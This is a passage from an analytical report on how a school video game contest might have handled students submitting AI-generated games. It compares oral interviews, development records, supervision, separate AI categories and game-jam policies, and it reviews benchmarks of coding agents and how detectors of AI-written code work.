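
The University of Sydney has built its assessment policy on similar reasoning. Its "two-lane approach" divides all assessment into secure tasks, which students do in person under supervision, and open tasks, which are mainly for learning and allow students to use any AI. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects anything in between, such as a "traffic light" scheme that permits AI for some purposes only, on the grounds that a restriction nobody can enforce makes the results less valid. *Why banning the banning of AI in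 assessment*, an essay by a supporter of the approach, calls such restrictions "discursive" and contrasts them with "structural" changes to the task. ACER's response to AI was almost entirely discursive, since it consisted of rules for students and advice for judges.

The University of Sydney estimates in its *TL;DR* that only about 15% of its roughly 30,000 assessments in 2024 were secure, and it considers securing every one too expensive and intrusive. It wants secure tasks at the points where it has to vouch for what a student can do. For the Challenge, that point was the award of a prize. ACER could have left most of the contest alone and checked only the teams that stood to win.

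*The off ramp*, an essay by one of the open lane's critics, calls teaching AI skills through open tasks "terrible pedagogy". But ACER could have adopted a secure check without letting students use AI freely in the rest of the contest.

Universities must be able to show that their graduates have learned what the degree requires, and they pay staff to examine them. The Challenge relied on volunteers and had less at stake, since ACER was giving away hoodies. ACER could have settled for a check that caught most generated games, even if a determined cheat could still beat it.

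### Asking students about their code

The simplest check is a short interview. A judge reads the code beforehand, picks two or three parts, and asks what they do and why the team wrote them that way. Students who made the game should be able to say something about, for example, how the program detects a shark touching a diver. Students who typed one request into a coding agent may never have seen that part of the code.

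*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) recommends such interviews instead of homework or alongside it. Students who present AI-written code have to guess which parts they will be asked about and explain them convincingly, which is difficult without understanding the material.

In the most relevant trial, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (*Explain Your Code*, 2026) examined 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. Each then sat in a recorded room and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions from an AI examiner about specific lines of their own code. The examiner made its questions harder or easier depending on the previous answer.

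In a comparison of 216 cases, students' scores for their answers had almost no correlation with the quality of the code they had submitted (−0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but correlated moderately with their average degree grades (0.42). If the same were true of the Challenge, a judge who awarded full technical marks for elegant code would have learned very little about what the team understood. However, Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared their AI examiner's marks with those of human examiners, and the correlation with grades may only mean that good students are better at explaining things.

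*Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 course in which 12 teaching assistants interviewed 203 students on up to 60 small programming tasks, for three to five minutes per task. To pass, students had to have a working program and answer a question about it. Students reported finishing 11,093 tasks and eventually passed the questioning on 10,885 (98.1%).

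This does not mean that 98% of the programs were the students' own, because students could try again as often as they liked, the records keep only the final result, and a student could have copied a program and then learned to explain it. But the course does show that a dozen examiners with a common set of rules can hold many very short interviews. At three to five minutes each, the 11,093 tasks would have taken about 555 to 925 hours, not counting repeat attempts.

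Interviews test whether students understand their code, which is not quite the same as whether they wrote it. A judge who took a poor answer as proof of cheating would accuse many innocent children. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues, from before ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners whose programs had passed automated tests struggled to explain them.

Some dishonest students also pass authorship interviews. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes a course whose instructors usually hid students' own code from them during interviews, because clever cheaters could study it quickly and appear to know it well. Hiding the code works for a short exercise, but nobody can discuss a whole game from memory, so a Challenge judge would have had to show the code and rely on good questions.

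Whether ACER should have objected to a student who cheated but prepared well for an interview depends on what the contest was for. A student who generated a game in July and could explain every line by October would have broken the rule on small chunks, but would also have learned a fair amount of programming. In practice, interviews would have replaced ACER's rule about who wrote the code with a test of whether students understood it. That might have been an improvement, as long as ACER told students in advance.

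Team entries are harder to check because ACER encouraged teams to divide the work, so a student who drew the artwork might honestly know nothing about the code. Judges would have had to question each member about their own part, and 15 minutes would leave less than four minutes for each member of a team of four. Questions about art and music are also harder to devise than questions about code, since a question about why a character is a certain colour has no wrong answer.

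### Asking for a change to the game

A judge can make the interview harder to prepare for by asking the team to change the game on the spot, for instance so that a door opens only after the player has collected three shells. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of an online workshop on assessment in computing, raises the same idea for university courses, with students modifying their own homework in real time. According to *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, asking a student to rewrite a small part of a program often reveals copying, because a student who copied it might panic or produce something that looks very different.

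An honest eleven-year-old might also panic in front of two strangers. A live change mainly shows that students can find their way around the program. In Scratch, where the blocks are easy to read, a child who knows the tool could probably make a small change to a game that AI had built, so the judge would need to pick a change that depended on how that particular game worked.

During a video call, a student could get answers from a coding agent on a second screen. The University of Sydney lists online oral exams, along with videos that use the student's own face and voice, among the assessments that AI can already complete without being reliably detected. Faking a face would take a lot of effort to win a hoodie, but a student could easily get help from a chatbot or an older brother just out of view. A mentor in the room could prevent this if they were willing to.

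### Looking at earlier versions

Judges could also have asked for records of how the students made the game, such as saved versions, drafts and screen recordings. Over three months of development, these records would usually show placeholder art, abandoned ideas and bugs that the students later fixed.

For 2026, ACER let teams submit and edit their entries throughout the season, according to the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, so it could have required uploads in June and July and a final one in September. Many teams might have had the files ready. ACER's *Mentors handbook 2022* (2022) suggests that teams store shared files in the cloud, agree on file names and backups, and use software to track tasks.

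A coding agent can fake a record of a game's development. It can build the game in stages as easily as all at once, add a few bugs to fix later, and write a diary about fixing them. Uploads dated by ACER would be harder to fake than a folder of files handed over at the end, because the student would have to start early and keep coming back. But some honest teams would look suspicious, such as those that lost their files or did all their work in the last fortnight.

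Somebody would also have to review all this material, and the first-round judges had only 24 days for their existing work. Earlier versions of the games would have been most useful for suggesting interview questions. Students could easily answer "Why did you take the submarine out after June?" if they had made that change themselves. A diary invented by a coding agent would help them answer only if they had read it.

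### Watching the work, and vouching for it

Supervising students as they make a game gives better evidence of authorship than anything a judge can work out from the finished entry. West End State School, which entered 23 teams in 2025, had this supervision more or less by accident. David Jeffery's teams worked at lunchtimes in a technology-filled room that hundreds of other children used each week. He told Teacher that "everyone sees how the teams organise and how hard they work", so a team that arrived with a finished game would have had to explain how they made it.

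Even there, students shared their files online and could keep working at home. To supervise all the work, ACER would have had to confine it to school hours, which would have ruled out projects like the one the Reddit parent's son and his friends made in their own time. One supervised session would have been more realistic. Each team could have built a small feature without AI while a teacher watched, and the teacher could have uploaded it the same day for judges to compare with the final game, though a team could still have rehearsed the feature at home. The University of Sydney also warns that earpieces, smart glasses and smart watches are making supervision harder and more intrusive, but this matters less in a Year 5 classroom than in a university exam hall.

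A signed declaration from the mentor would have been the simplest check. ACER already asked mentors to agree to the rules at registration, and it could have asked them at submission to confirm who had made the game. But mentors can only vouch for what they have seen. Parents who mentor their own children want them to do well, and a teacher with 23 teams may sign 23 forms without much thought. A form with specific questions would be better than a general promise of honesty, because mentors who lied would have to invent details. It could cover how often the mentor saw the team at work, where, and which AI tools the team used.

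An in-person final would have been the hardest check to cheat. Finalists could have explained their games, changed them on request, and perhaps made something small on the spot, without a second screen or anyone out of view. Coaching would still have helped, and a strong teammate could have covered for a weak one. The greater obstacle was Australia's size. The 30 finalist teams of 2026 could have included up to 120 students, and the six prize-winning teams came from four states, including Western Australia. Flying all the finalists and supervising adults to one city would have cost far more than anything else ACER did for the contest.

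### What interviews would have cost

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from ACER. They are based on one 15-minute interview per team with two judges, in a season with 354 entries, as in 2025, and 30 finalists, as in 2026.

| Teams interviewed | Number of interviews | Judge-hours of questioning | Judge-hours with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 354 | 177 | about 300 |
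| Finalists only | 30 | 15 | about 26 |
| Twice as many teams as there are places in the finals | 60 | 30 | about 52 |
| Finalists and one in ten of the rest | 62 | 31 | about 53 |

The last column includes staff time beyond the interview itself. Sarne and colleagues cite Ellis and colleagues (2026), who described a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. The exams took about 180 hours of staff time, of which questioning took about 105 hours if one person examined each student. The table applies the same ratio of total staff time to questioning time.

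Interviewing every team was a plausible option. Divided among 50 volunteers, 177 hours comes to about three and a half hours each, or six with the overhead. But the volunteers would have had to do this on top of playing, scoring and commenting on the games, and somebody would have had to arrange 354 appointments, each to suit two judges, a mentor and up to four children. ACER could not have managed this if it was already short of judges, which is possible but unproven.

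Universities face the same limit. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) notes two recurring problems in research on oral exams in computing: examiners' hours rise with the number of students, and examiners are consistent only if they follow a script. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) says that, below doctoral level, universities often reserve oral exams for students whose marks are close to a grade boundary. Interviewing only the finalists likewise limits interviews to the cases where a wrong decision matters most.

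AI could do some of the interviewing. The model in the Bar-Ilan trial cost an average of at most $1.37 per sitting. At that rate, one sitting for each of 354 teams would cost at most about $485. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a spoken version at New York University's Stern School of Business, which examined classes of 36 and 37 students. But Sarne and colleagues report that the three AI graders in the New York system agreed poorly until they had read one another's assessments, and that even then only 29% of their ratings matched exactly. The Bar-Ilan staff also vetted a pool of topics for each assignment, which is feasible when the whole class writes the same program, but every Challenge team made a different game. It would also be a little odd to use AI for judging when the concern is that AI is doing the children's work.

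### What the cheap version leaves unsolved

Fifteen hours is not much time, and ACER could surely have found it. The finals judges already had two weeks to study 30 games. Interviews with the finalists would have made it much harder for an entirely AI-generated game to win.

Interviewing only the finalists would not have helped the teams that never reached the final. Suppose that two of the five finalists in a category had generated their games. The judges might have caught both, but the honest teams in sixth and seventh place would already have lost their chance. ACER could have reduced this problem by interviewing the top ten in each category before choosing the finalists. This would have taken about 30 judge-hours in total, and ACER had a free week between the two rounds. Whether ten would have been enough depends on how many generated entries there were, which ACER has not disclosed.

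Most teams would have noticed no difference if only finalists were interviewed. First-round judges would still have scored several hundred games without knowing who made them, and some would have spent an evening writing careful advice to a student who had never opened the code. The interviews would also have done little about ACER's other complaint, that AI had moved the program away from its purpose, because a student who did not expect to reach the final had no reason to fear an interview there.

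Random interviews would have extended the checks to more teams. Questioning one in ten of the remaining teams would have added about 16 judge-hours, and any team that generated its game would have risked being questioned. If ACER had announced the draw in advance, it could also have questioned a team without accusing it of anything. In the course that Sharma and colleagues studied, the instructor similarly re-examined randomly chosen tasks, mainly to check on the assistants, and almost always agreed with them.

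### Children are not undergraduates

All of these trials involved university students. The Challenge's youngest entrants were about eight, and ACER would have had to work out for itself how to interview them.

The first concern with interviews is child safety. Judges had previously only opened files, but in an interview they would meet children, at least on a screen. ACER would presumably have wanted each judge to hold the Working With Children Check that it required of mentors. Its 2026 appeal for judges asked for knowledge of a game platform and did not mention the check. Many judges were teachers and had probably passed such screening for their jobs, but a game developer volunteering for a few evenings might not have. ACER would also have needed parents' permission for the interview, and a mentor or parent in the room.

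Requiring students to make their games under supervision at school would have excluded home-schooled students, and possibly teams whose members attended different schools, which ACER expressly allowed in 2022. A video interview would have been fairer to those teams. A student on a remote property with a poor connection might have needed to send written answers instead, which are the easiest kind to get from a chatbot.

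Teachers would have had to find time for the interviews. At half an hour each, interviews with Jeffery's 23 teams would have taken eleven and a half hours. He ran the contest outside lessons, and a school with a less enthusiastic mentor might have stopped entering. Lodge and colleagues describe a related risk for universities, which may hurry to secure assessment by falling back on familiar supervised tests that can widen existing inequalities and do less to help students learn.

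Any spoken interview would disadvantage shy students and those who speak English as a second language. To reduce this disadvantage, Sarne and colleagues had students type their answers, let them take the exam in Hebrew or English, and gave extra time to those entitled to it. Their system also assessed authorship separately from understanding, so that a nervous student would not look like an impostor, and any doubts about authorship went to staff without affecting the grade. ACER could have copied that separation. Typing would suit a fifteen-year-old better than a child in Year 3, who might prefer to point at the screen.

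*Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites Reckinger and Reckinger's finding that students' stress fell after their first oral exam. That is somewhat reassuring for a university course with several exams, but a Challenge team would have had one interview a year, so many children would never have had a second. Publishing sample questions and letting students try again would have helped.

### A contest without prizes

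ACER could have avoided most of these difficulties by giving up prizes. If no team could win, none would have gained an advantage by hiding its use of AI, and none would have lost a place because a judge was wrong about authorship. Judges could have spent all their time on the written comments.

West End State School already did something like this alongside the contest. Every team that finished a game went up on a "Legends board", classmates and families could play the games online, and all the teams were due to attend an end-of-year party. After the KitKatz team submitted its game, its members checked every day how many people had played it and what they had written.

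However, the same school shows what ACER would have given up. Other students cheered the teams through each round of judging, new posters announced the results, and the principal danced when KitKatz won. Jeffery said the children saw the Challenge as "more real" than school, and the national competition was probably part of the reason. The University of Sydney faces a similar trade-off in its open lane. It suggests that such tasks might be pass/fail, with markers concentrating on feedback, but still wants them to count for something because marks get students to make an effort.

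ACER could also have combined the two. Every team would have received written comments without a score, and teams that wanted to compete would have agreed to an interview when they registered. If 100 teams had chosen to compete, interviewing them would have taken 50 judge-hours. A child who dreaded being questioned could still have made a game and received a judge's comments, but would have given up the chance of winning.

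## The case for letting students use AI freely

ACER could have let students use any AI tool for any part of a game and awarded prizes for the result. Judges would then not have needed to check who wrote the code, no team could have broken the AI rules, and honest teams would have lost nothing by describing how they worked.

Nobody in the coverage made this case in full. The few Reddit users who defended the students did not explain how an open contest would work. Fuller arguments come from teachers, developers and companies that run contests for games made with AI.

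### Judging the idea instead of the code

To make a good game, a student has to come up with a worthwhile idea, decide what the player can do, notice when a level is boring and work out why. Writing code is one way to turn those decisions into a game, and ACER already accepted others. CMR4 made Riptide Run, a 2026 winner, in GDevelop, whose users can choose conditions and actions from menus instead of writing code. Technical competency earned only about a tenth of the marks. Someone who supports letting students use AI freely could say that ACER was already judging design more than coding.

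Coding agents are only partly comparable to GDevelop and Scratch, because an agent also supplies the game's logic. A child who drags blocks together still has to work out that the shark must touch the diver before the diver loses a life.

AI could also bring in students who would otherwise never finish a game. A team with a good idea, no confident programmer and a mentor who cannot code may give up after a few weeks, and ACER had started the Challenge for students who were turning away from STEM. An executive at a young independent studio in California described a similar benefit in GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), the January report of a survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, saying that AI made the team "capable of achieving more than we would without it".

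GDC also questioned more than 100 educators, identifying them only by role and place. An educator in India wanted every student to learn to use AI, because those who did not would be "jobless in the future". A game design teacher in Panama avoids AI for environmental reasons but lets students use it for code if they can explain how and why the result works.

The Panama teacher's condition would suit a contest. A team could pitch its idea, let the judges play the game, and then explain how it works and which of the AI's suggestions it rejected. Washington State University (WSU, 2026) gives similar guidance to the judges of its business plan competition, where teams must be able to defend their work in real time. If a team's materials are polished but its understanding is weak, judges are to lower its marks for preparedness, feasibility and execution, without adding a penalty for AI. TISB Hacks'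 *AI Usage Policy*, written for a school programming contest, has an "Explain Test" for code, though it also discourages students from generating whole features with AI.

An open contest like this would need the interviews that ACER never held, but they would be easier to conduct because a judge could ask about AI without implying that the team had cheated.

### What professionals do with AI

GDC (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games for its January report, and 36% of them used generative AI in their jobs. The figure was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. GDC also asked the people who used AI what they used it for. The last column of the table shows their answers as a share of all respondents, calculated by multiplying each figure by 36%.

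| Use of generative AI | Share of users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | about 29% |
| Help with code | 47% | about 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | about 13% |
| Making assets such as art | 19% | about 7% |
| Features that players use directly | 5% | about 2% |

About one respondent in six therefore used AI for code. That figure is probably out of date, since several people wrote in the coding agent Claude Code, which GDC had not listed as an answer. GDC published a newer survey in November 2026, two days after the press reported the end of the Challenge. Lane's *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (2026) reports that the share of developers using generative AI had risen only slightly, to 40%. IT之家's *GDC调查* (2026) reports that 57% of those users used it daily.

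Other surveys give much higher figures. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) describes 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders, more than half of whom said AI was not deeply embedded in production. In Japan, an industry association found that almost 86% of developers used AI, up from 51% in 2025 (TechSpot, *Almost 86% of Japanese game developers are using AI in their workflows*, 2026). They used it mainly for debugging but also for some in-game assets (Haddick, *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*, 2026). Part of the gap comes from counting studios instead of people, because a studio with 200 staff "uses AI" if a handful of them do. In GDC's January survey, 52% of respondents said their company or department used AI, while 36% used it themselves.

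Professionals are also much less enthusiastic than the argument suggests. In January, 52% of GDC's respondents thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, and only 7% thought its impact was positive. Among game programmers, 59% thought it was negative. *GDC 調查* (林, 2026) reports that the overall negative figure was 55% by November, and that 27% of developers at the largest studios felt encouraged or pressed to use AI, compared with 9% at independent studios. One developer in Ukraine, quoted in Wccftech's *AI is theft, I have to use it, otherwise I'll get fired*, uses AI for fear of losing the job.

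These opinions don't refute the argument from professional practice, because a student may need to know how to use a tool they dislike. But in January, professionals mostly used AI to look things up, plan, and get help with code they were responsible for. ACER's rules already allowed students to use AI for small chunks of code and for finding bugs. Preparing students for industry work is therefore a good reason to permit AI, but a weaker reason to let it build the whole game.

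Brainstorming is also among the tasks that professionals in the survey most often ask AI to help with, which creates a difficulty for a contest that scores ideas. A student can ask AI for an ocean game with an unusual twist as easily as for the code. If ACER had stopped asking who wrote the code, it would soon have faced the same question about the idea.

### Epic's AI MegaJam

In an article on the closure, Ernicke pointed out that another organiser, Epic Games, was about to welcome AI. Epic, which makes the Unreal Engine and *Fortnite*, held its AI MegaJam from 12 to 15 November 2026. The event was a game jam, in which people make games on a theme within a short fixed time.

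The rules summarised in Epic Games' *2026 Epic AI MegaJam* (2026) allowed teams of up to five people and any number of AI agents. Entrants had to be 18 or over and build their game in Unreal Engine or its *Fortnite* version. They could use other people's art if they had a licence and listed it. They could not start before the jam, and they had to declare anything they had made earlier. So even Epic relied on entrants to be honest about some things, such as earlier work, though not about their use of AI.

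Epic at first required entrants to its game jam to use AI. In October it withdrew the requirement and told them they could use "as little or as much AI as you want", PC Gamer's *Epic announces game jam where you have to use AI* reports. Under the final rules, the amount of AI in a game would not affect its eligibility or score, according to Kaneko's *AI-free "fih-aura farming" game tops popularity ranking* (2026). The year before, a reply in Epic Games' forum thread *Register now for the 2025 Epic MegaJam* (2025) had told entrants that their work should contain nothing made by generative AI.

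The jam drew 2,782 entries, almost eight times as many as the Challenge had in 2025. Epic offered $65,000 in prizes and grants of up to $50,000 per team, so openness to AI was not the only attraction. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the sponsors and, like Epic, had products to promote.

Epic Games' *Vibe your way to $50k* (2026) lists a $2,500 "Glass Box" award for the development log that best showed how a team had used AI. The award countered the temptation to hide AI use, because teams competing for it gained by describing that use fully, whereas ACER's entrants risked losing marks for doing so. ACER could have copied this idea cheaply by offering a hoodie for the most useful account of working with AI.

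Epic has until 29 January 2027 to announce the winners. For its 2025 jams, it used a detailed rubric and industry judges, including its own staff, and it has historically not released scores, according to Epic Games' *2025 Epic MegaJam & Mega Stack "O" Jam Update* (2025). 80 Level's *Show off what you can do with Unreal Engine* (2025) lists up to five points each for use of the theme and for fun among the 2025 MegaJam's criteria. Judges can award such points without knowing how an entrant made the game.

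ACER's judges had a harder job than Epic's because their written comments were useful only if they knew what the students had contributed. An entrant in another of Epic's 2025 jams complained on its forum about not even receiving scores. Epic's example therefore shows how to choose winners without policing AI, but offers little guidance on how to teach the entrants.

### The fish that used no AI

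*LSD:FIH* attracted the most attention of any entry. The player controls a fish with hands and feet, a cigarette and an enormous rifle. Its developer, PolyCube, said the game took four days to make and involved no AI. Within days of the deadline, the game topped the "Popular" ranking on itch.io, the site that hosted the entries.

Kaneko notes that this ranking does not decide the winners. GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games held a gen AI game jam* describes votes "absolutely pouring in", but the entry page, PolyCube's *LSD:FIH* (2026), showed 21 comments and no ratings. The game was popular in that many people looked at it and liked it, and part of the appeal was surely the joke of entering an AI-free game in an AI jam. One commenter hoped it would win "the slop jam".

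The organiser of the Atari Homebrew Awards feared that AI games would crowd out handmade ones if he admitted both. *LSD:FIH* is still encouraging for supporters of open AI use, because it is a handmade game that stood out among thousands. But its developer, PolyCube, was not a beginner. One commenter remembered an earlier PolyCube game. A ten-year-old's first attempt at a jumping fish would be much easier to overlook.

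No one appears to have checked PolyCube's claim either, and under Epic's rules no one needed to. A false claim would have brought the game undeserved publicity but no extra points.

### Giving marks for the use of AI

A contest could also score how well entrants use AI. In August 2026, voters in the AI Browser Game Jam 4 rated each game overall and for fun, graphics, audio, theme and "AI Usage". The jam received 126 entries and 1,034 ratings, with a median of seven ratings per game (Focaccai, 2026).

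That last score's name could refer to how much AI a game contained, how skilfully its maker used it, or how original the use was. Voters see the finished game and whatever its maker has written about it, so the score measures how impressive the AI use looked, and perhaps partly how much they liked the game. Six of the seven highest-placed games were also in the top nine for AI use, and the overall winner, Plug & Prosper, also came first for AI use.

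The exception shows how much small differences in ratings can change these rankings. Riders Of The Nine Planes and Last Call tied for fourth place overall, but for AI use they came 66th and sixth. Each had seven ratings, and their averages in that category were 3.429 and 4.143, a total difference of five stars.

For a school contest, the larger problem is that the score cannot show what the student did or understood. Suppose one student accepts the first game a coding agent produces, while another rejects four versions, finds out why the enemies get stuck and rewrites the rules for their movement. If the two games look alike, voters have no basis for giving the second student a higher score. And if judges took the score to measure how much AI a student used, a student who wrote all the code by hand would get the lowest mark.

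Judges would learn more from an account of how students made their game. Bezi, which makes an AI assistant, held a game jam in September with a separate track for teams that used the assistant (Bezi, 2026). Those teams had to post a log of how they had used it, which features they used most and any tips they had discovered. These questions suited a company looking for feedback on its product. ACER would have had to ask students about mistakes and changes instead, and then talk with them to check their answers.

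### Paid tools and minimum ages

ACER barred paid platforms and assets so that no team could buy an advantage. Unrestricted use of AI would let teams buy one again. A family that pays for a coding agent generally gets a stronger model and more hours of work from it than a family that relies on a free version, and a judge could not tell from the entry which one a team had used.

Supporters can reply that the Challenge was never equal. A child whose mother programs for a living always had expert help at home, and even a free chatbot gives other children something similar. This argument is more convincing for help with a problem than for generating whole games, where a paid tool may do everything. ACER could have restricted entrants to free tools, but it would again have had to rely on their honesty.

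Giving every team the same tool would have been better. Some of Epic's AI partners promised entrants credits for their products, and ACER could have sought a sponsor to do the same for schools. Families could still have paid for a stronger tool, but every team would have had at least the sponsored one.

Even if all students could use AI, boys might use it more than girls. According to 林, 45% of men and 33% of women used generative AI at work in GDC's November survey, compared with 41% and 35% in January. Children may not share these adults' habits, but ACER had started the Challenge partly to interest girls in STEM, so it would have needed to watch whether allowing AI discouraged them.

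Age limits are harder to get around. AI companies set minimum ages for their services, commonly 13 or 18, and almost every student in Years 3 to 6 is under 13. Epic avoided the problem by admitting only adults, and even its student prize was for people in higher education. A teacher could type a class's requests into the AI, or a school could use a service approved for children. But a teacher who turns a vague request into a clear one has done some of the design, and a student working at home would need a parent to do the typing.

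### Adults who can already program

The professionals in GDC's surveys and many of the entrants in Epic's jam knew how to make games before they used AI to speed up the work, so they can tell when its code is clumsy or its level design is dull. A ten-year-old often can't, and may accept any game that runs. A game design student in Illinois told GDC, "I feel like using AI would run counter to my goals", because the point of being at school was to learn the skills. Of the 50 students in that survey, 39% used AI for their studies, compared with 58% of the educators.

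A supporter could answer that children learn judgement by making things and seeing what goes wrong, and that AI lets them make ten games in the time it used to take to make one. Experiments could test whether they learn more that way. They might also enjoy it less. The owner of a Norwegian studio told GDC that the studio had no use for AI-made assets because "creating the game is what gives us joy", and the Reddit parent described something similar.

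These objections are weakest for the oldest entrants. Students in Years 10 to 12 are roughly 15 to 18, so most are old enough for at least some AI services. The prize-winning teams in that category in 2026 used Pygame Zero and Godot, which normally involve writing code. ACER could have let these students use AI freely and kept its old limits for the younger categories.

### A separate AI category

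ACER could also have let students choose between a category with unlimited AI and one that banned it. Those who wanted to experiment with coding agents could have done so openly, and the rest would have competed against others who worked without AI.

The second category would still have needed a boundary because someone who wanted a prize for handmade work could have entered a generated game there, as at the Atari awards.

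Moving the limit on AI use does not make it easier to enforce. IFComp, an interactive fiction contest, requires humans to create everything the player sees but allows authors limited use of AI during development (*Rules for the Competition*, 2026). The organisers still have to trust authors about who wrote the words. At the other extreme, *Cursor Vibe Jam 2026* (2026), a guide on the site of the game engine company Summer Engine, describes a "90-percent-AI format" for a jam that received 945 games. A 90% minimum is as hard to measure as ACER's small chunk.

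However, ACER would only have had to check for AI use in the non-AI category. A student who entered a handmade game in the AI category, as PolyCube did at Epic's jam, would have harmed nobody. ACER could have set no minimum or maximum for AI use in the AI category, and interviewed only the likely winners of the non-AI one. Fewer students would have cheated, too, because those who simply wanted to use AI could have entered the AI category.

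Both categories would still have needed a rule limiting help from adults. If a parent thinks of the game and types the requests, the student has contributed nothing, even if the rules allow unlimited use of AI. ACER already banned help from outside the team, but a parent used to need some programming skill and many evenings to build a child's game, whereas with a coding agent one evening might be enough.

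## Can judges tell what a student made?

The arguments for closing the contest and for adding authorship checks are both based on the assumption that judges could no longer tell from a finished entry who had made it. ACER said only that this had become "harder". How hard it was depends on how good AI-made games were when entries closed on 9 September 2026, and on whether the game, the code or the design document would have contained signs that AI had made the entry.

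### What coding agents could build

Five weeks before that deadline, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, gave Claude Fable 5 the contents of an old tweet about a game in which raccoons carry out a robbery. The model built a complete working game, and Willison thought it had done "a pretty good job". Two days later Willison gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same prompt, and this time the system generated the textures as well. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (2026) calls the result "a much better game".

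Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, give a better idea of how often agents succeed than two successes by an experienced programmer. Several use Godot, the engine ACER required in one category. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 tasks based on Godot tutorials, such as adding a walking animation, and the best agent completed 53.8%. Newer models had overtaken those tested, including GPT-5.4, by September. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) requires agents to make complete Godot games from a written description. The best agent scored 41.5% overall, with 55% for basic mechanics and 37% for art.

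*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the task closest to what ACER asked of students. The agents received a short brief, some ready-made art and a video of the intended game, then wrote a design document and built the game in Godot. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 50.4 out of 100. It scored 59.7 on a related task in which the researchers supplied the full design document.

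Agents did better in Unity, the engine behind the 2026 winner Capture the Ocean. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 77 tasks in unfinished Unity projects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.5% overall, with 90% on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 66% and cost an average of $1.94 per task, compared with about $25 for Sol, so a family would not have needed the most expensive system.

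ACER also accepted games that ran in a web browser. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents build two-dimensional browser games from 100 long design documents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.0 out of 100 for following the documents, and nearly all its games ran. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) set 108 tasks that were more ambitious, most of them in 3D, and let agents work for hours from an empty folder. The best agent scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games worked as specified.

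These scores understate the problem for ACER because they measure how closely an agent followed someone else's specification. A student who wanted to cheat had no specification to follow and needed only an ocean game that a judge could play for a few minutes. The student could also generate five games and submit the best.

Winning without doing any work would have been harder. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) describes 50 tasks on five game engines, including Godot and Unity. When agents worked alone, a player could reach the ending of their games in only 16% of runs. When engineers worked with coding agents, their games scored close to the maximum. A student without an engineer's skills can still play the game, notice that a level is impossible and tell the agent to fix it. The generated games most likely to reach a final were therefore probably those in which a student had done some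 testing and directing. Because that student contributed to the game, it is even harder to decide who made it.

### Scratch

Scratch may have been harder for AI than the other platforms, though the evidence comes from older models. *See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 83 small Scratch tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 78.3% when it could add and connect blocks by typing commands. When agents had to drag the blocks with a mouse, as a child does, the best one solved 14.5%.

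Scratch's drag-and-drop interface does little to prevent cheating, because a student can ask a chatbot which blocks to use and drag them into place. Scratch also stores each project as structured data, which an AI agent could in principle write directly.

Models had more difficulty getting the blocks to do the right thing. *NL2Scratch* (Do, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn descriptions of behaviour into Scratch programs. Even models that produced valid blocks more than 93% of the time matched the intended behaviour perfectly in fewer than 19% of cases. But the strongest model tested was GPT-4.1, which was far behind the models students could use in 2026. The tasks in both studies were also much smaller than a whole game. Those in Zhang and colleagues' study required changes to about nine blocks on average.

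### Clues in the game itself

AI-made games have typical faults. Zhou and colleagues found that agents seldom looked at what they had built. Taking and viewing pictures of the game made up less than 8% of their actions in every system tested. The code almost always compiled, meaning Unity could turn it into a running program. The stronger agents tended to create the right objects but put them in the wrong place or make them the wrong size. A judge might suspect a game that has polished code but misplaced objects, such as a treasure chest floating outside the level.

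Beginners make the same kinds of mistakes, however. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could program individual rules of play in Godot, such as letting a character climb low steps but not high ones. In about three-quarters of the failed tests, the game ran but broke one of its rules. School contest judges will have seen games like that from students. Entrants can also remove these faults by playing the game and asking the agent for corrections, so the faults are least useful for identifying the best generated entries.

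### How detectors of AI code work

Ordinary plagiarism checkers miss most AI-written code because they look for passages that match other programs. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* explains that AI-written code is new each time.

A teacher can get around this by having AI solve the assignment several times and adding those solutions to the comparison. *Same Same But Different* (2025) suggests this because programs written by GPT-4 resembled one another more than programs written by people did. The method works when the whole class writes the same program. ACER's judges could have generated a few dozen ocean games, but a shark-dodging game and a fishing simulator would have little code in common even if the same model wrote both.

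Other detectors look for a style. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) starts from the idea that a model probably has its own coding habits, as human programmers do. To build such a detector, researchers collect programs known to be written by a person or by a model. *Whodunit* (2024), for example, used 798 human solutions and 798 GPT-4 solutions to the same 399 Python problems. The researchers then measure features of each program, which might include average line length or the share of lines that are comments. A machine-learning system finds the combination of measurements that best separates the two groups and uses it to score new programs. Whoever runs the detector chooses the score above which a program counts as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI code but also flags more honest work.

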